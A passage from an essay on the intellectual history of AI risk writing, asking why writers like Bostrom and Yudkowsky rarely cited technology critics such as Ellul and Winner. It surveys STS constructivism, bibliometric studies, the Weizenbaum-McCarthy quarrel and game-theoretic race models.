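In the mid-1980s, less than ten years after Winner's book, many STS researchers turned to social constructivism, the view that social groups and their choices shape technology. The philosopher Philip Brey writes in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that they then produced dozens of books and hundreds of articles, most of them historical case studies of particular innovations. They had largely stopped writing about technology as a whole, which had been the critics' subject.

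A constructivist who studies the bicycle, for example, begins with the groups that had an interest in it. These groups wanted different things from a bicycle and disagreed about what counted as a good one. The researcher follows their disputes until the groups settle on a shared interpretation, a point constructivists call closure. After that, people take the design for granted and easily forget that it could have turned out differently.

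The strictest constructivists also followed a rule they called symmetry. Researchers were not to explain a design's success by its actual merits, because they could not judge those merits independently of the people they were studying. This rule excluded Ellul's theory that the more efficient method wins once people compare methods. A strict constructivist could ask only how some people had persuaded others that a method was efficient. Milder constructivists accepted that technologies have real properties and effects, but still looked for the social choices behind them.

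The constructivists also had historical evidence. Brey reports that several of them, including Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, thought Ellul's and Winner's accounts of technological change did not fit the facts. Many historians agreed. According to the publisher's description of *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection edited by Smith (1994), historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally find social products that democracies can control. Winner himself had accepted part of this view. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he called attention to social circumstances an antidote to the naive idea that technology develops solely by an internal dynamic.

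But he thought the constructivists had taken it too far. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Winner (1993) accused them of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He thought they explained how a device came to exist but lost interest in what it did to people. He also complained that they ignored groups that had been shut out of shaping a technology, overlooked causes deeper than the actions of particular groups, and avoided moral judgements.

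Brey thought these charges were mostly accurate when Winner made them. He regarded three of them as complaints about how little the constructivists had chosen to study, which did not make their findings wrong. The charge about deeper causes was more serious, because a researcher who looks only at the groups involved in a decision will miss any cause outside them. Brey added that some constructivists had since begun to study consequences, though this was still not their main concern.

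AI risk writers wanted to know what a technology would do to people, but for much of the 1980s and 1990s the leading school of technology studies was working on a different question. That neglect of consequences probably mattered as much for these writers as Ellul's reputation did.

### "Technological determinism" as a term of dismissal

The constructivists usually called the view they rejected technological determinism. Chandler (1995) warned students that sociologists often used "determinist" as a term of abuse, although he thought determinism was still the most popular theory of how technology and society are related. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) wrote that the defeat of determinism had become one of the main origin stories of technology studies.

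Dotson, himself an STS scholar, thought the field had misjudged the critics. A strict determinist believes that technology changes society in predictable, law-like ways, and Dotson doubted that any serious scholar held that view. In his reading, Ellul and Winner thought technology escaped control for social reasons: societies judged new technologies by efficiency or profit, ignored other values, and left the decisions to innovators, officials and markets. He granted that Ellul might have paid too little attention to social factors, but did not think this made Ellul a strict determinist.

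The mislabelling made the critics look less useful than they were. A reader who knew Ellul only as a determinist would expect him to say that machines obey laws of their own. Ellul's theory, as Dotson describes it, is much closer to the structural argument, in which companies adopt AI because competition leaves them little choice.

*On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article by Dafoe that Kulveit and colleagues cite, is the most systematic look at the label's reputation. Dafoe searched Google Scholar for the term in three leading journals (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science*, and *Technology and Culture*) and took the 20 highest-ranked results from each, 60 in all. He wrote that scholars used the term mainly to dismiss certain claims about technology.

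That agrees with Chandler and Dotson, but 60 references are a small sample, and Dafoe, who was defending a version of determinism, reviewed them himself. His search may also have missed scholars who sympathised with Ellul but avoided a term that their opponents used as an insult. The review measured opinions of determinism, and someone could reject determinism and still cite Winner with respect.

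### What Dafoe learned at Cornell

Dafoe had met this attitude as a student, and he described it in February 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers AI risk. As an undergraduate he had become interested in large historical patterns that nobody seemed to have chosen. His examples included the return of the German and Japanese economies to their earlier growth paths after the Second World War, and Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors that fit on a chip. He thought such regularities would be hard to explain if history were just the sum of what people tried to achieve.

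He began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for its work on the social construction of technology. He recalled that when he raised his question there, the department told him that the idea was wrong, that it was technological determinism, a straw man, and that "No one is serious about this."

Dafoe thought the constructivists' methods, ethnography and sociology, were good for finding out how people reached a particular decision. In the records of such decisions, the constructivists found people with interests and ideas. But he thought they were wrong to conclude that large patterns did not exist when their methods were poorly suited to detecting them. As a result, he said, historians of technology had since done very little work on the bigger questions.

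Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the constructivists also had a moral motive. People who adopt a harmful technology often say that competition forced them to, and a constructivist can answer that they chose it and are responsible for it. Dafoe agreed, and said that critics now made the same argument about AI, objecting that talk of artificial general intelligence as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. He replied that people who want to shape history need to know where their efforts will last and where the pressure against them is too strong.

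This disagreement suggests that closer contact with STS might not have led AI risk writers to Ellul. A constructivist would have seen someone who argued that competition would force companies to hand control to AI as another determinist, and would more naturally have advised dropping the argument than reading earlier versions of it.

Dafoe kept his interest in the subject. In the interview he named Winner, Mumford and Ellul as scholars who had treated technology as a force with its own agency, and he explained what each meant. In his own theory, military-economic adaptationism, he attributes that apparent agency to competition between groups. He later became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, so at least one of the people who built the study of AI risk knew the critics well enough to summarise them in conversation.

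### Where the AI risk writers worked

Most of the other writers came from fields further from the critics' own. Bostrom trained in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, in which Heidegger and Marcuse were marginal. Russell, Hendrycks, Critch and Krueger came from computer science, Hanson came from economics, and Yudkowsky had no university training. Christiano and Critch published their essays on how AI might go wrong as posts on internet forums.

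In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

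Ahmed and colleagues began with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Ahmed and colleagues thought that many real careers resembled hers. The people in this story would have had little reason to recommend Ellul to her.

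The paper appeared in the journal *First Monday*, in a special issue critical of the AI industry. According to a passage from the issue, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists restrict what computer scientists can say in their own publications. Ahmed and colleagues therefore wrote as outsiders with doubts about the community's influence. Their account of the four activities is still useful, but it describes how ideas circulate and includes no count of who cites whom.

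Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped the drawbacks of academic life by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of its strengths. Peer review could be one of them. A referee from another discipline can tell an author that somebody made the same argument in 1954. Forum commenters are less likely to notice this because they have mostly read the same things as the author.

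Forum readers also had their own preferences about writing style. When someone posted the abstract and introduction by Ahmed and colleagues on LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk writers publish, one reader complained that the paragraphs were long and the main point was hard to find. This is only one comment, but a reader with those preferences would probably not have read much of *The Technological Society*.

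### What the studies of collaboration measured

Researchers have tried in two recent studies to measure how isolated AI safety research is. Both studies compared it with AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as biased decisions and unfair treatment. Neither was designed to measure its distance from Ellul or any other critic of autonomous technology.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who wrote papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one safety or ethics keyword and that a language model judged relevant. They used the keywords to classify each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed. Their co-authorship network included only the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the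 collection.

Roytburg and Miller reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. Safety specialists worked with other safety specialists in 73.5 per cent of their collaborations, and ethics specialists worked with other ethics specialists in 68.2 per cent of theirs. Among pairs with one author from each field, 16.9 per cent were connected by a chain of at most five co-author links. This share rose to 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

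Roytburg and Miller also concluded that safety and ethics depended on a handful of brokers, but most of the concentration they found comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everybody. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields. With the labels shuffled, the share was still 52.9 per cent, so the division between the fields adds only about five percentage points. More than half of the authors in the network also counted as mixed, meaning that they had done some work that touched on both subjects.

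Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citation because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence. Their results therefore show who worked together, but not what those people read. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, and their collection contains no books, forum posts or papers from before 2020, so it leaves out most of the works that made the takeover argument well known.

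The second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), comes closer to measuring citation. Kasirzadeh's own paper on two types of existential risk cites none of the critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the concerns of both. They left 19 papers out of the scoring because they could not obtain the full text.

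By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged, meaning that they scored low on both scales. About 60 per cent of the safety papers did not refer to AI ethics, compared with 75 per cent of the ethics papers that did not refer to AI safety, so the safety researchers were, if anything, the less insular group. Most of the references that did exist were brief.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Citations of the critics |
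|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Co-authorship | 83.1% of collaborations were within one field | Not measured |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | References to the other field and engagement with it | 95.4% of papers were disengaged | Not measured |

The scores are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields' concerns, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their judgements where they found those reasons convincing, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62 but meant they were no longer an independent check on the model.

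A low score is also normal for many of these papers. About a fifth of the disengaged ones dealt with robustness, which includes keeping a system reliable when someone tries to trick it, and such work often doesn't require discussing social theory. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, found that AI safety covers much more than existential risk. Both collections therefore include many authors who are not AI risk writers in the sense used here.

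AI ethics would be a useful stand-in for the critics if its researchers regularly cited them. One reason to expect this is that Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics partly to STS and critical theory, Marcuse's tradition. But most of STS had rejected Ellul, and Roytburg and Miller's source for critical theory is an article about Michel Foucault, a French philosopher of a later generation. If AI ethics researchers also seldom cite Ellul or Marcuse, closer collaboration with them would have done little to bring the critics into writing on AI risk.

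Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields work side by side without real engagement, researchers in one may "rediscover" ideas from the other and not cite them. Hendrycks's mild version of autonomous technology, for which he gave no source, could be an example. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe rediscovery only as a possible effect and do not count how often it happened.

Somebody could use the published annotated collection to find papers on AI ethics and AI safety and count their references to Ellul, Mumford and Winner. If ethics researchers cited these critics often and safety researchers hardly ever did, the distance between the fields would help explain the missing citations. If neither group cited them, the more likely cause would be that the specialists had already stopped recommending them.

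### Did authors trained in social science cite them more?

The prediction clearly holds in one comparison, though it involves very few people. Dafoe, who studied technology and society at Cornell, cited Winner and could name two of the other critics from memory. The computer scientists Critch, Krueger and Hendrycks cited none of the five critics.

Dafoe is also an unusual social scientist. He was interested in the question before he reached Cornell, and his teachers there discouraged him from pursuing it. He learned in his training who the critics were and that he should not take them seriously, and he kept reading partly because he disagreed. Other students may have learned the same names and accepted that judgment. He also cited Winner in an article about technological determinism, where Winner would have been hard to leave out, so the citation doesn't show that he cited the critics when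 he wrote about AI.

Kasirzadeh fits the prediction less well. She is a philosopher who draws on recent work on technology and society, including an article from *Social Studies of Science*, one of the three journals in Dafoe's survey, yet she cites none of the critics. If distance from the social study of technology were the whole explanation, she should have been among the first to mention them. Her reference list makes more sense if the specialists had stopped citing the critics, because a reader who enters the field through its recent literature is likely to find mainly other recent literature.

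Kulveit and colleagues were also close to the critics, since Dafoe's article could have led them to Winner. Academic distance may explain why they did not ordinarily read the critics, but not why they stopped at Dafoe's article and did not go on to Winner.

AI risk writers could draw on other disciplines when they wanted to. Critch and Krueger used work on industrial disasters, and Hendrycks used work on evolution. Researchers were still active in both areas and would gladly recommend the literature. By the time Critch and Krueger were writing, Ellul had few such advocates in technology studies.

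A better test could compare researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI with technical researchers. The Centre's researchers worked on the politics and economics of AI, and Dafoe, its founding director, knew the critics' work. If training in social science made the difference, they should have cited Ellul or Winner more often than the technical researchers did, even in work that Dafoe did not write. No one has yet compared the two groups' reference lists.

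## Did the critics' hostility to modern technology put AI risk writers off?

Writers may know a book well and still not cite it because they dislike its tone. Ellul wrote that technique had put people under a harsh new necessity, while many of the first AI risk writers hoped that technology would cure ageing and make people more intelligent. If this difference in attitude explains the missing citations, we would expect AI risk writers to have cited the milder critics more than the bitter ones, and those most enthusiastic about technology to have cited the critics least.

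### What the early AI risk writers hoped for

Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and disease. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement academically respectable. In his 2005 history, Bostrom names himself, Yudkowsky and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler as transhumanists who made reducing existential risks a central concern. He also remembers Hanson as one of the movement's more thoughtful regulars in the mid-1990s. Much of the early writing on AI risk therefore came from people who hoped for very powerful technology and feared that it would go wrong.

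Their idea of a catastrophe reflected this hope. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, giving up advanced technology for good might count as a catastrophe, even if people lived peacefully without it. Ellul did not write as if going without future inventions would be a disaster.

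Both attitudes appeared in the argument over Bill Joy's proposal in 2000 that researchers give up developments in AI, nanotechnology and genetics because of the risks. Joy was a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. According to Bostrom, several people replied that a ban would be unrealistic and would deprive everyone of great benefits. They also said it might increase the danger by driving the work underground or to parts of the world where people were less hesitant.

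Only the reply about benefits depends on enthusiasm for technology. The other replies assume that people cannot stop a technology while somebody else is willing to develop it. Joy's opponents could have supported that assumption by quoting Winner on rival nations. Joy could have quoted Ellul, who in later essays called for an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree to do less than they are capable of. The New Atlantis notes that Ellul did not make clear how anyone would bring this about.

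### Where Bostrom placed the critics

Bostrom called the opponents of transhumanism bioconservatives, meaning people who object to using technology to expand human capacities or change human biology. He traced their ideas to a long and mixed list of sources, including ancient taboos, the Romantic view of nature, the Luddites and Marx. The list also includes various Continental philosophers' criticism of technology, technocracy and the "rationalistic mindset". Heidegger and Marcuse would belong there, and Mumford would fit under the next item, foes of the military-industrial complex, but Bostrom named none of the three in the list. Heidegger appears in the text only as a teacher of the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Bostrom also counted as a bioconservative.

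Bostrom was rather dismissive of the critics' remedies, which he said ranged from machine-smashing and communist revolution "to buying 'organic', to yoga (José Ortega y Gasset)". Someone who first came across the critics in this list would expect nostalgia, and would not learn that some of them had tried to explain why institutions adopt technologies that hardly anyone wants.

But Bostrom did cite hostile authors when he had a reason to. He quoted Leon Kass, the chairman of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, who thought that disgust could express a "deep wisdom", and Francis Fukuyama, who had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. He had already published a reply to Fukuyama in 2004. He also named C. S. Lewis as an influence on Kass, and Joe Carlsmith, a later AI risk writer, devoted an essay to Lewis. So an author could thoroughly oppose what transhumanists wanted and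 still get their attention. Kass and Fukuyama had the advantage of sitting on a presidential council when bioethicists were proposing bans on human enhancement. By 2005 all five mid-century critics were dead, and no one was preparing laws based on Ellul's advice.

Bostrom was not simply contemptuous of his opponents, either. At the end of his history, he suggests that transhumanists could be more sensitive to the worry that technology might erode subtle human values, a worry Ellul and Marcuse had written whole books about.

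### How scientists and engineers received Ellul

The participants at the Santa Barbara conference of March 1962 disagreed about Ellul's essay. According to The New Atlantis, the Jesuit priest and English professor Walter Ong agreed with much of it but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, raised hardly any objection except that the notion of technique was too broad. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, mocked Ellul, blaming his pessimism on "a diet of printed paper" and saying that optimists like himself had grown up on wood shavings and metal filings. With this joke he questioned whether a scholar is entitled to judge technology at all, but did not address Ellul's argument.

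Some reviewers of the English translation did address the argument. In the reviews that The New Atlantis collects, one critic wrote that Ellul had defined technique so broadly that he was bound to lump all social development together. A sociology professor thought the thesis was unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition. A 1964 article in *The New York Review of Books* said that Ellul supplied no factual information and called him hostile to modern technology. The first two objections could easily have put off a scientifically trained reader who didn't care whether Ellul was hostile to technology. Robert Merton, the sociologist who introduced the translation, had tried to forestall the charge of hostility by assuring readers that the book was not "a latter-day Luddite tract".

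Merton's assurance did not convince Ellul's reviewer in *Reason*, an American libertarian magazine. The review describes technique as a "devil-word" that means whatever Ellul wants it to mean, and calls him a dishonest philosopher who denies that he has a thesis. The reviewer thought Ellul's utopia would be one of cottage industry and living close to the earth, and predicted a retreat into "a new Dark Age" if anybody followed him. The review ends by dismissing autonomous technique as fantasy. *Reason*'s website gives no date for the review, but the reviewer had the 1967 paperback and the magazine was founded in 1968.

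Ellul had not proposed a return to cottage industry. One of the most common complaints against him was that he rejected every remedy he considered. The review in *Reason* is still informative, because some early transhumanists had similar politics. According to Bostrom, the Extropians, an influential group whose mailing list introduced many people to transhumanism in the 1990s, originally had "a clear libertarian flavor". They could easily have shared the reviewer's opinion, but there is no record of what they thought of Ellul.

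The civil engineer Samuel Florman replied for the profession in *The Existential Pleasures of Engineering* (1976). He grouped Ellul, Mumford, Dubos and others as "antitechnologists" and objected that they treated technology as a force with a life of its own, whereas he thought it expressed what people wanted. Marcuse would have asked where those wants came from. Florman also thought the antitechnologists had missed how satisfying engineering could be, physically and mentally. Even so, many engineers probably saw more of their own lives in Florman's book than in Ellul's.

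Some technology enthusiasts accepted the thesis. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology is autonomous and, as The New Atlantis points out, seemed quite favourable to the idea. He compared technology to a very complex organism that often follows its own urges. An AI risk writer who disliked Ellul's gloom could likewise have borrowed his description of technology.

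Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995, took much of his thinking about industrial society from Ellul's *The Technological Society*. His crimes made Ellul awkward to cite, but no AI risk writer seems to have given this as a reason for avoiding him, and Joy quoted a long passage from Kaczynski's manifesto.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

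In 1976 the critics' ideas caused a quarrel among AI researchers. Weizenbaum, who had corresponded with Mumford and whom Winner thanked in his preface, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, arguing that computers should not do certain things even if they can. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* summarises the book as a caution against confusing people with machines. John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked the book in a review he circulated in draft.

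McCarthy (1976) began by saying that Weizenbaum was using computer science as an example to support the view of Mumford, Ellul and Theodore Roszak, a historian of the counterculture, that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong. This is a loose description of Ellul, whose main subject was efficiency. McCarthy also complained that Weizenbaum was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. Taken literally, Weizenbaum's objection to analysing living things as sets of interacting parts would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though McCarthy doubted that he meant it literally.

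A later draft added that the book owed much of its rhetoric and politics to the new left, the radical student movement of the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that people had once used "pinko" and "commie" for the same purpose. Two days later, McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, said he had been struck by the chapter title "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason" and by Weizenbaum's assumption that his readers thought American policy in Vietnam was murderous. McCarthy wanted to defend the Defense Department because he thought the estrangement between scientists and the military had hurt the country. Like Bostrom later, he took the Frankfurt School's term "instrumental reason" as a sign that the writer using it was an opponent.

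Much of the quarrel was about psychotherapy. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped that computer programs could treat patients, and Weizenbaum considered the idea obscene. McCarthy had no objection to such a program if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a cure can do too much harm. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy does not cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. He also thought researchers needed to understand mental processes better before working on a computer therapist.

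McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum pointed to a page where he had said he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He claimed that a computer would learn from a different kind of experience, so its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs. McCarthy disagreed, citing people who are both deaf and blind and still arrive at a view of the world much like everyone else's. Later AI risk writers were closer to Weizenbaum on this question. Yudkowsky built much of his 2008 chapter on the idea that an artificial mind might be very unlike a human one.

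They also differed over who should control research. McCarthy thought the technology assessment movement, which wanted to examine the effects of new technologies in advance, was seeking the power to approve scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He argued that once someone calls a line of research obscene, other people will start asking how to prevent it. He also worried that vague moral pronouncements attract would-be priests, who then decide what the words require. This puzzled Weizenbaum, who had written that people do not need experts to tell them what is right. McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum did not intend to set himself up as a judge.

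Fear of outside control might well have turned AI researchers against the critics in 1976. But it is a poor explanation for why later AI risk writers rarely cited the critics, since some of these writers wanted the kind of control that McCarthy feared. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, called in 2025 for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

Weizenbaum denied being against technology. He called it a "cheap shot" to accuse anyone who mentions what has been lost of wanting to go back to an earlier age, because every modern writer he knew of understood that history cannot be reversed. He wanted people to recognise the losses their commitment to technology brings and look for ways to reduce them. *Reason* had made the same accusation against Ellul, and Weizenbaum's answer would have applied to Ellul too.

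Weizenbaum then asked whether McCarthy had "a logical calculus" that proved every idea of Mumford, Roszak or Ellul wrong. McCarthy admitted that he did not claim to have proved it. He challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate at MIT, but wanted to leave out academic politics, the merits of the Defense Department and the intellectual sources of either man's views. His proposed questions included whether science had become a slow-acting poison, whether a computer could understand people, and whether compulsive programmers existed "in a significant sense". The two leading computer scientists were arguing over a book in the critics' tradition, but they never discussed the thesis of autonomous technology. None of McCarthy's questions was about whether people control the technology they build, which was Ellul and Winner's subject.

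### What the other readers made of the book

Other scientists were less hostile than McCarthy, and one of them, Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, provided the most direct evidence that tone mattered. He told McCarthy that McCarthy's review was very well done, and enclosed notes he had made after a seminar with Weizenbaum. In those notes, *Some Thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's Book* (1976), Kuipers wrote that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers had obscured some important concerns, which he would try to put "in a calmer way".

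Kuipers kept much of Weizenbaum's argument. He agreed that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from an intelligent computer, and thought this made a computer unsuitable as a psychiatrist or a judge. Weizenbaum had reached that conclusion on moral grounds, but Kuipers presented it as a technical judgement. He also warned that computers are far more capable of independent and unanticipated action than other machines, so it must be clear that a human is responsible for whatever they do. AI risk writers could have used both points. Kuipers mentions neither Mumford nor Ellul in his notes, so a reader who preferred his calmer version would not have learned where some of Weizenbaum's ideas came from. For a different opinion of technology, Kuipers recommended an article by Florman.

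Two more reviews came from Stanford. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought the book could help even readers it did not alarm to sharpen their moral criteria. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in a review with the same title, called it a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Stanford planned to publish both reviews with McCarthy's, along with comments by Weizenbaum. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that Lederberg seemed to have revised his review partly in response to those comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his. Ten years later, McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, was still referring people to his review.

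Weizenbaum's manner can also put off readers with no stake in AI. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) reread the whole book more than forty years after the German edition and found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. McCarthy had also complained of contradictions in 1976, so his irritation was more than a computer scientist's defence of his field.

These responses suggest that the critics' harsh tone made their ideas harder, but not impossible, to accept. Kuipers was a colleague of the people Weizenbaum had accused, yet he restated those of Weizenbaum's points he thought were right. AI risk writers after 2000 had less reason to be offended, since the accusations were not about them. Most of them also agreed with Weizenbaum that some AI research was dangerous.

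### Would a milder critic have been cited?

Winner is the obvious author to test this on because he was the most measured of the critics. An enthusiast for technology could have read him without feeling insulted. Yet neither he nor Ellul appears in the only three reference lists that anyone has checked for Winner.

Wiener, whom Kasirzadeh cites, was also worried about technology. In 1947 he publicly refused to share work that the military might use in guided missiles, and he warned that automation could put large numbers of people out of work. If alarm about technology were enough to keep an author from being cited, it should have counted against him too. But he was a mathematician who had worked on automatic control, so few readers could suspect him of disliking machines because he did not understand them.

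The known reference lists are weak evidence about enthusiasts, because none of the four works is by anyone Bostrom names as a transhumanist. All four were written by people worried enough about AI to have no obvious reason to find Ellul too gloomy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped for a good deal from technology, so the critics' tone is more likely to have put them off, but without their reference lists this is a guess.

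## Did a preference for formal models leave the critics with nothing to offer?

AI risk writers may have ignored the critics because they could do little with the critics' work. Many of these writers had trained in computer science, economics or analytic philosophy, where a good argument often takes the form of a model. The author names the actors, states what each wants, and works out when a result follows. Ellul and Mumford described tendencies across whole societies, and seldom said what would have to change for a tendency to stop. If this difference explains the missing citations, authors who wrote informally should have cited the critics more often than authors who used equations. A version of the critics' thesis with a clear causal mechanism should also have been more popular than the original.

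Ellul claimed that efficiency determines which method people use. A modeller would want to know who is comparing the methods, what a person loses by choosing the slower one, and how large a reward would change her mind. Ellul mostly offered more examples, which make the pattern easy to recognise but don't show when it would fail. This is close to what the sociology professor meant when he called the thesis unfalsifiable.

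### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) illustrates the formal way of arguing. It came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster.

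A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all *n* teams choose safety level *s*, winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when

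*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, where µ is the maximum capability, *e* is the level of enmity and *n* is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. If it is less, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

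The calculation changes when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the less capable it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. The table gives the probability of disaster for sample values, calculated from the formulas in the report.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
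|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a higher maximum capability, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team will win by taking desperate risks. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about the teams' capabilities.

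They drew several remedies from these results. Teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge, and funders could favour kinds of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. Teams could sometimes keep their progress secret, although secrecy makes trust harder to build. Anyone who doubts this advice can check the assumptions behind it. For instance, the model assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger its shortcuts create. A team that underestimated the danger would probably cut more corners than the formula predicts.

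The report lists seven references, including Good's 1965 essay and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but nothing by Winner or the five mid-century critics. Bostrom co-wrote it seven years before the earliest of the four works whose reference lists were already known. But an eight-page technical report has little room to cite predecessors, so the list is very weak evidence of what Bostrom had read.

### Two firms and a penalty

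A smaller example shows why a modeller might find Ellul unhelpful. Suppose two competing firms use AI and pay people to oversee it. Each firm earns 3 if both keep the oversight and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that firm earns 5 and its rival earns 0. The table shows one firm's earnings.

| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps oversight | 3 | 0 |
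| Firm drops oversight | 5 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its oversight, a firm gets 5 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its oversight, the firm gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. Dropping oversight is better in both cases, so both firms do it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a regulator charges 3 to any firm that drops oversight. If its rival keeps oversight, a firm then earns 2 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it; if the rival drops oversight, the firm earns −2 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. Both firms therefore keep their oversight. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect, but a penalty of 1.5 would not, because a firm would still earn 3.5 by dropping oversight against a rival that kept it.

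Ellul would have recognised how the firms got into this position, but he gave no reason to expect that a penalty of 3 would get them out of it and a penalty of 1.5 would not. He would probably have asked who would impose the penalty, which is a fair question. A regulator can supervise two firms in one country, but if the firms are in different countries, each government has to worry that a penalty will put its own firm behind. The governments then face the same choice as the firms, and no higher authority can impose the penalty of 3 on them.

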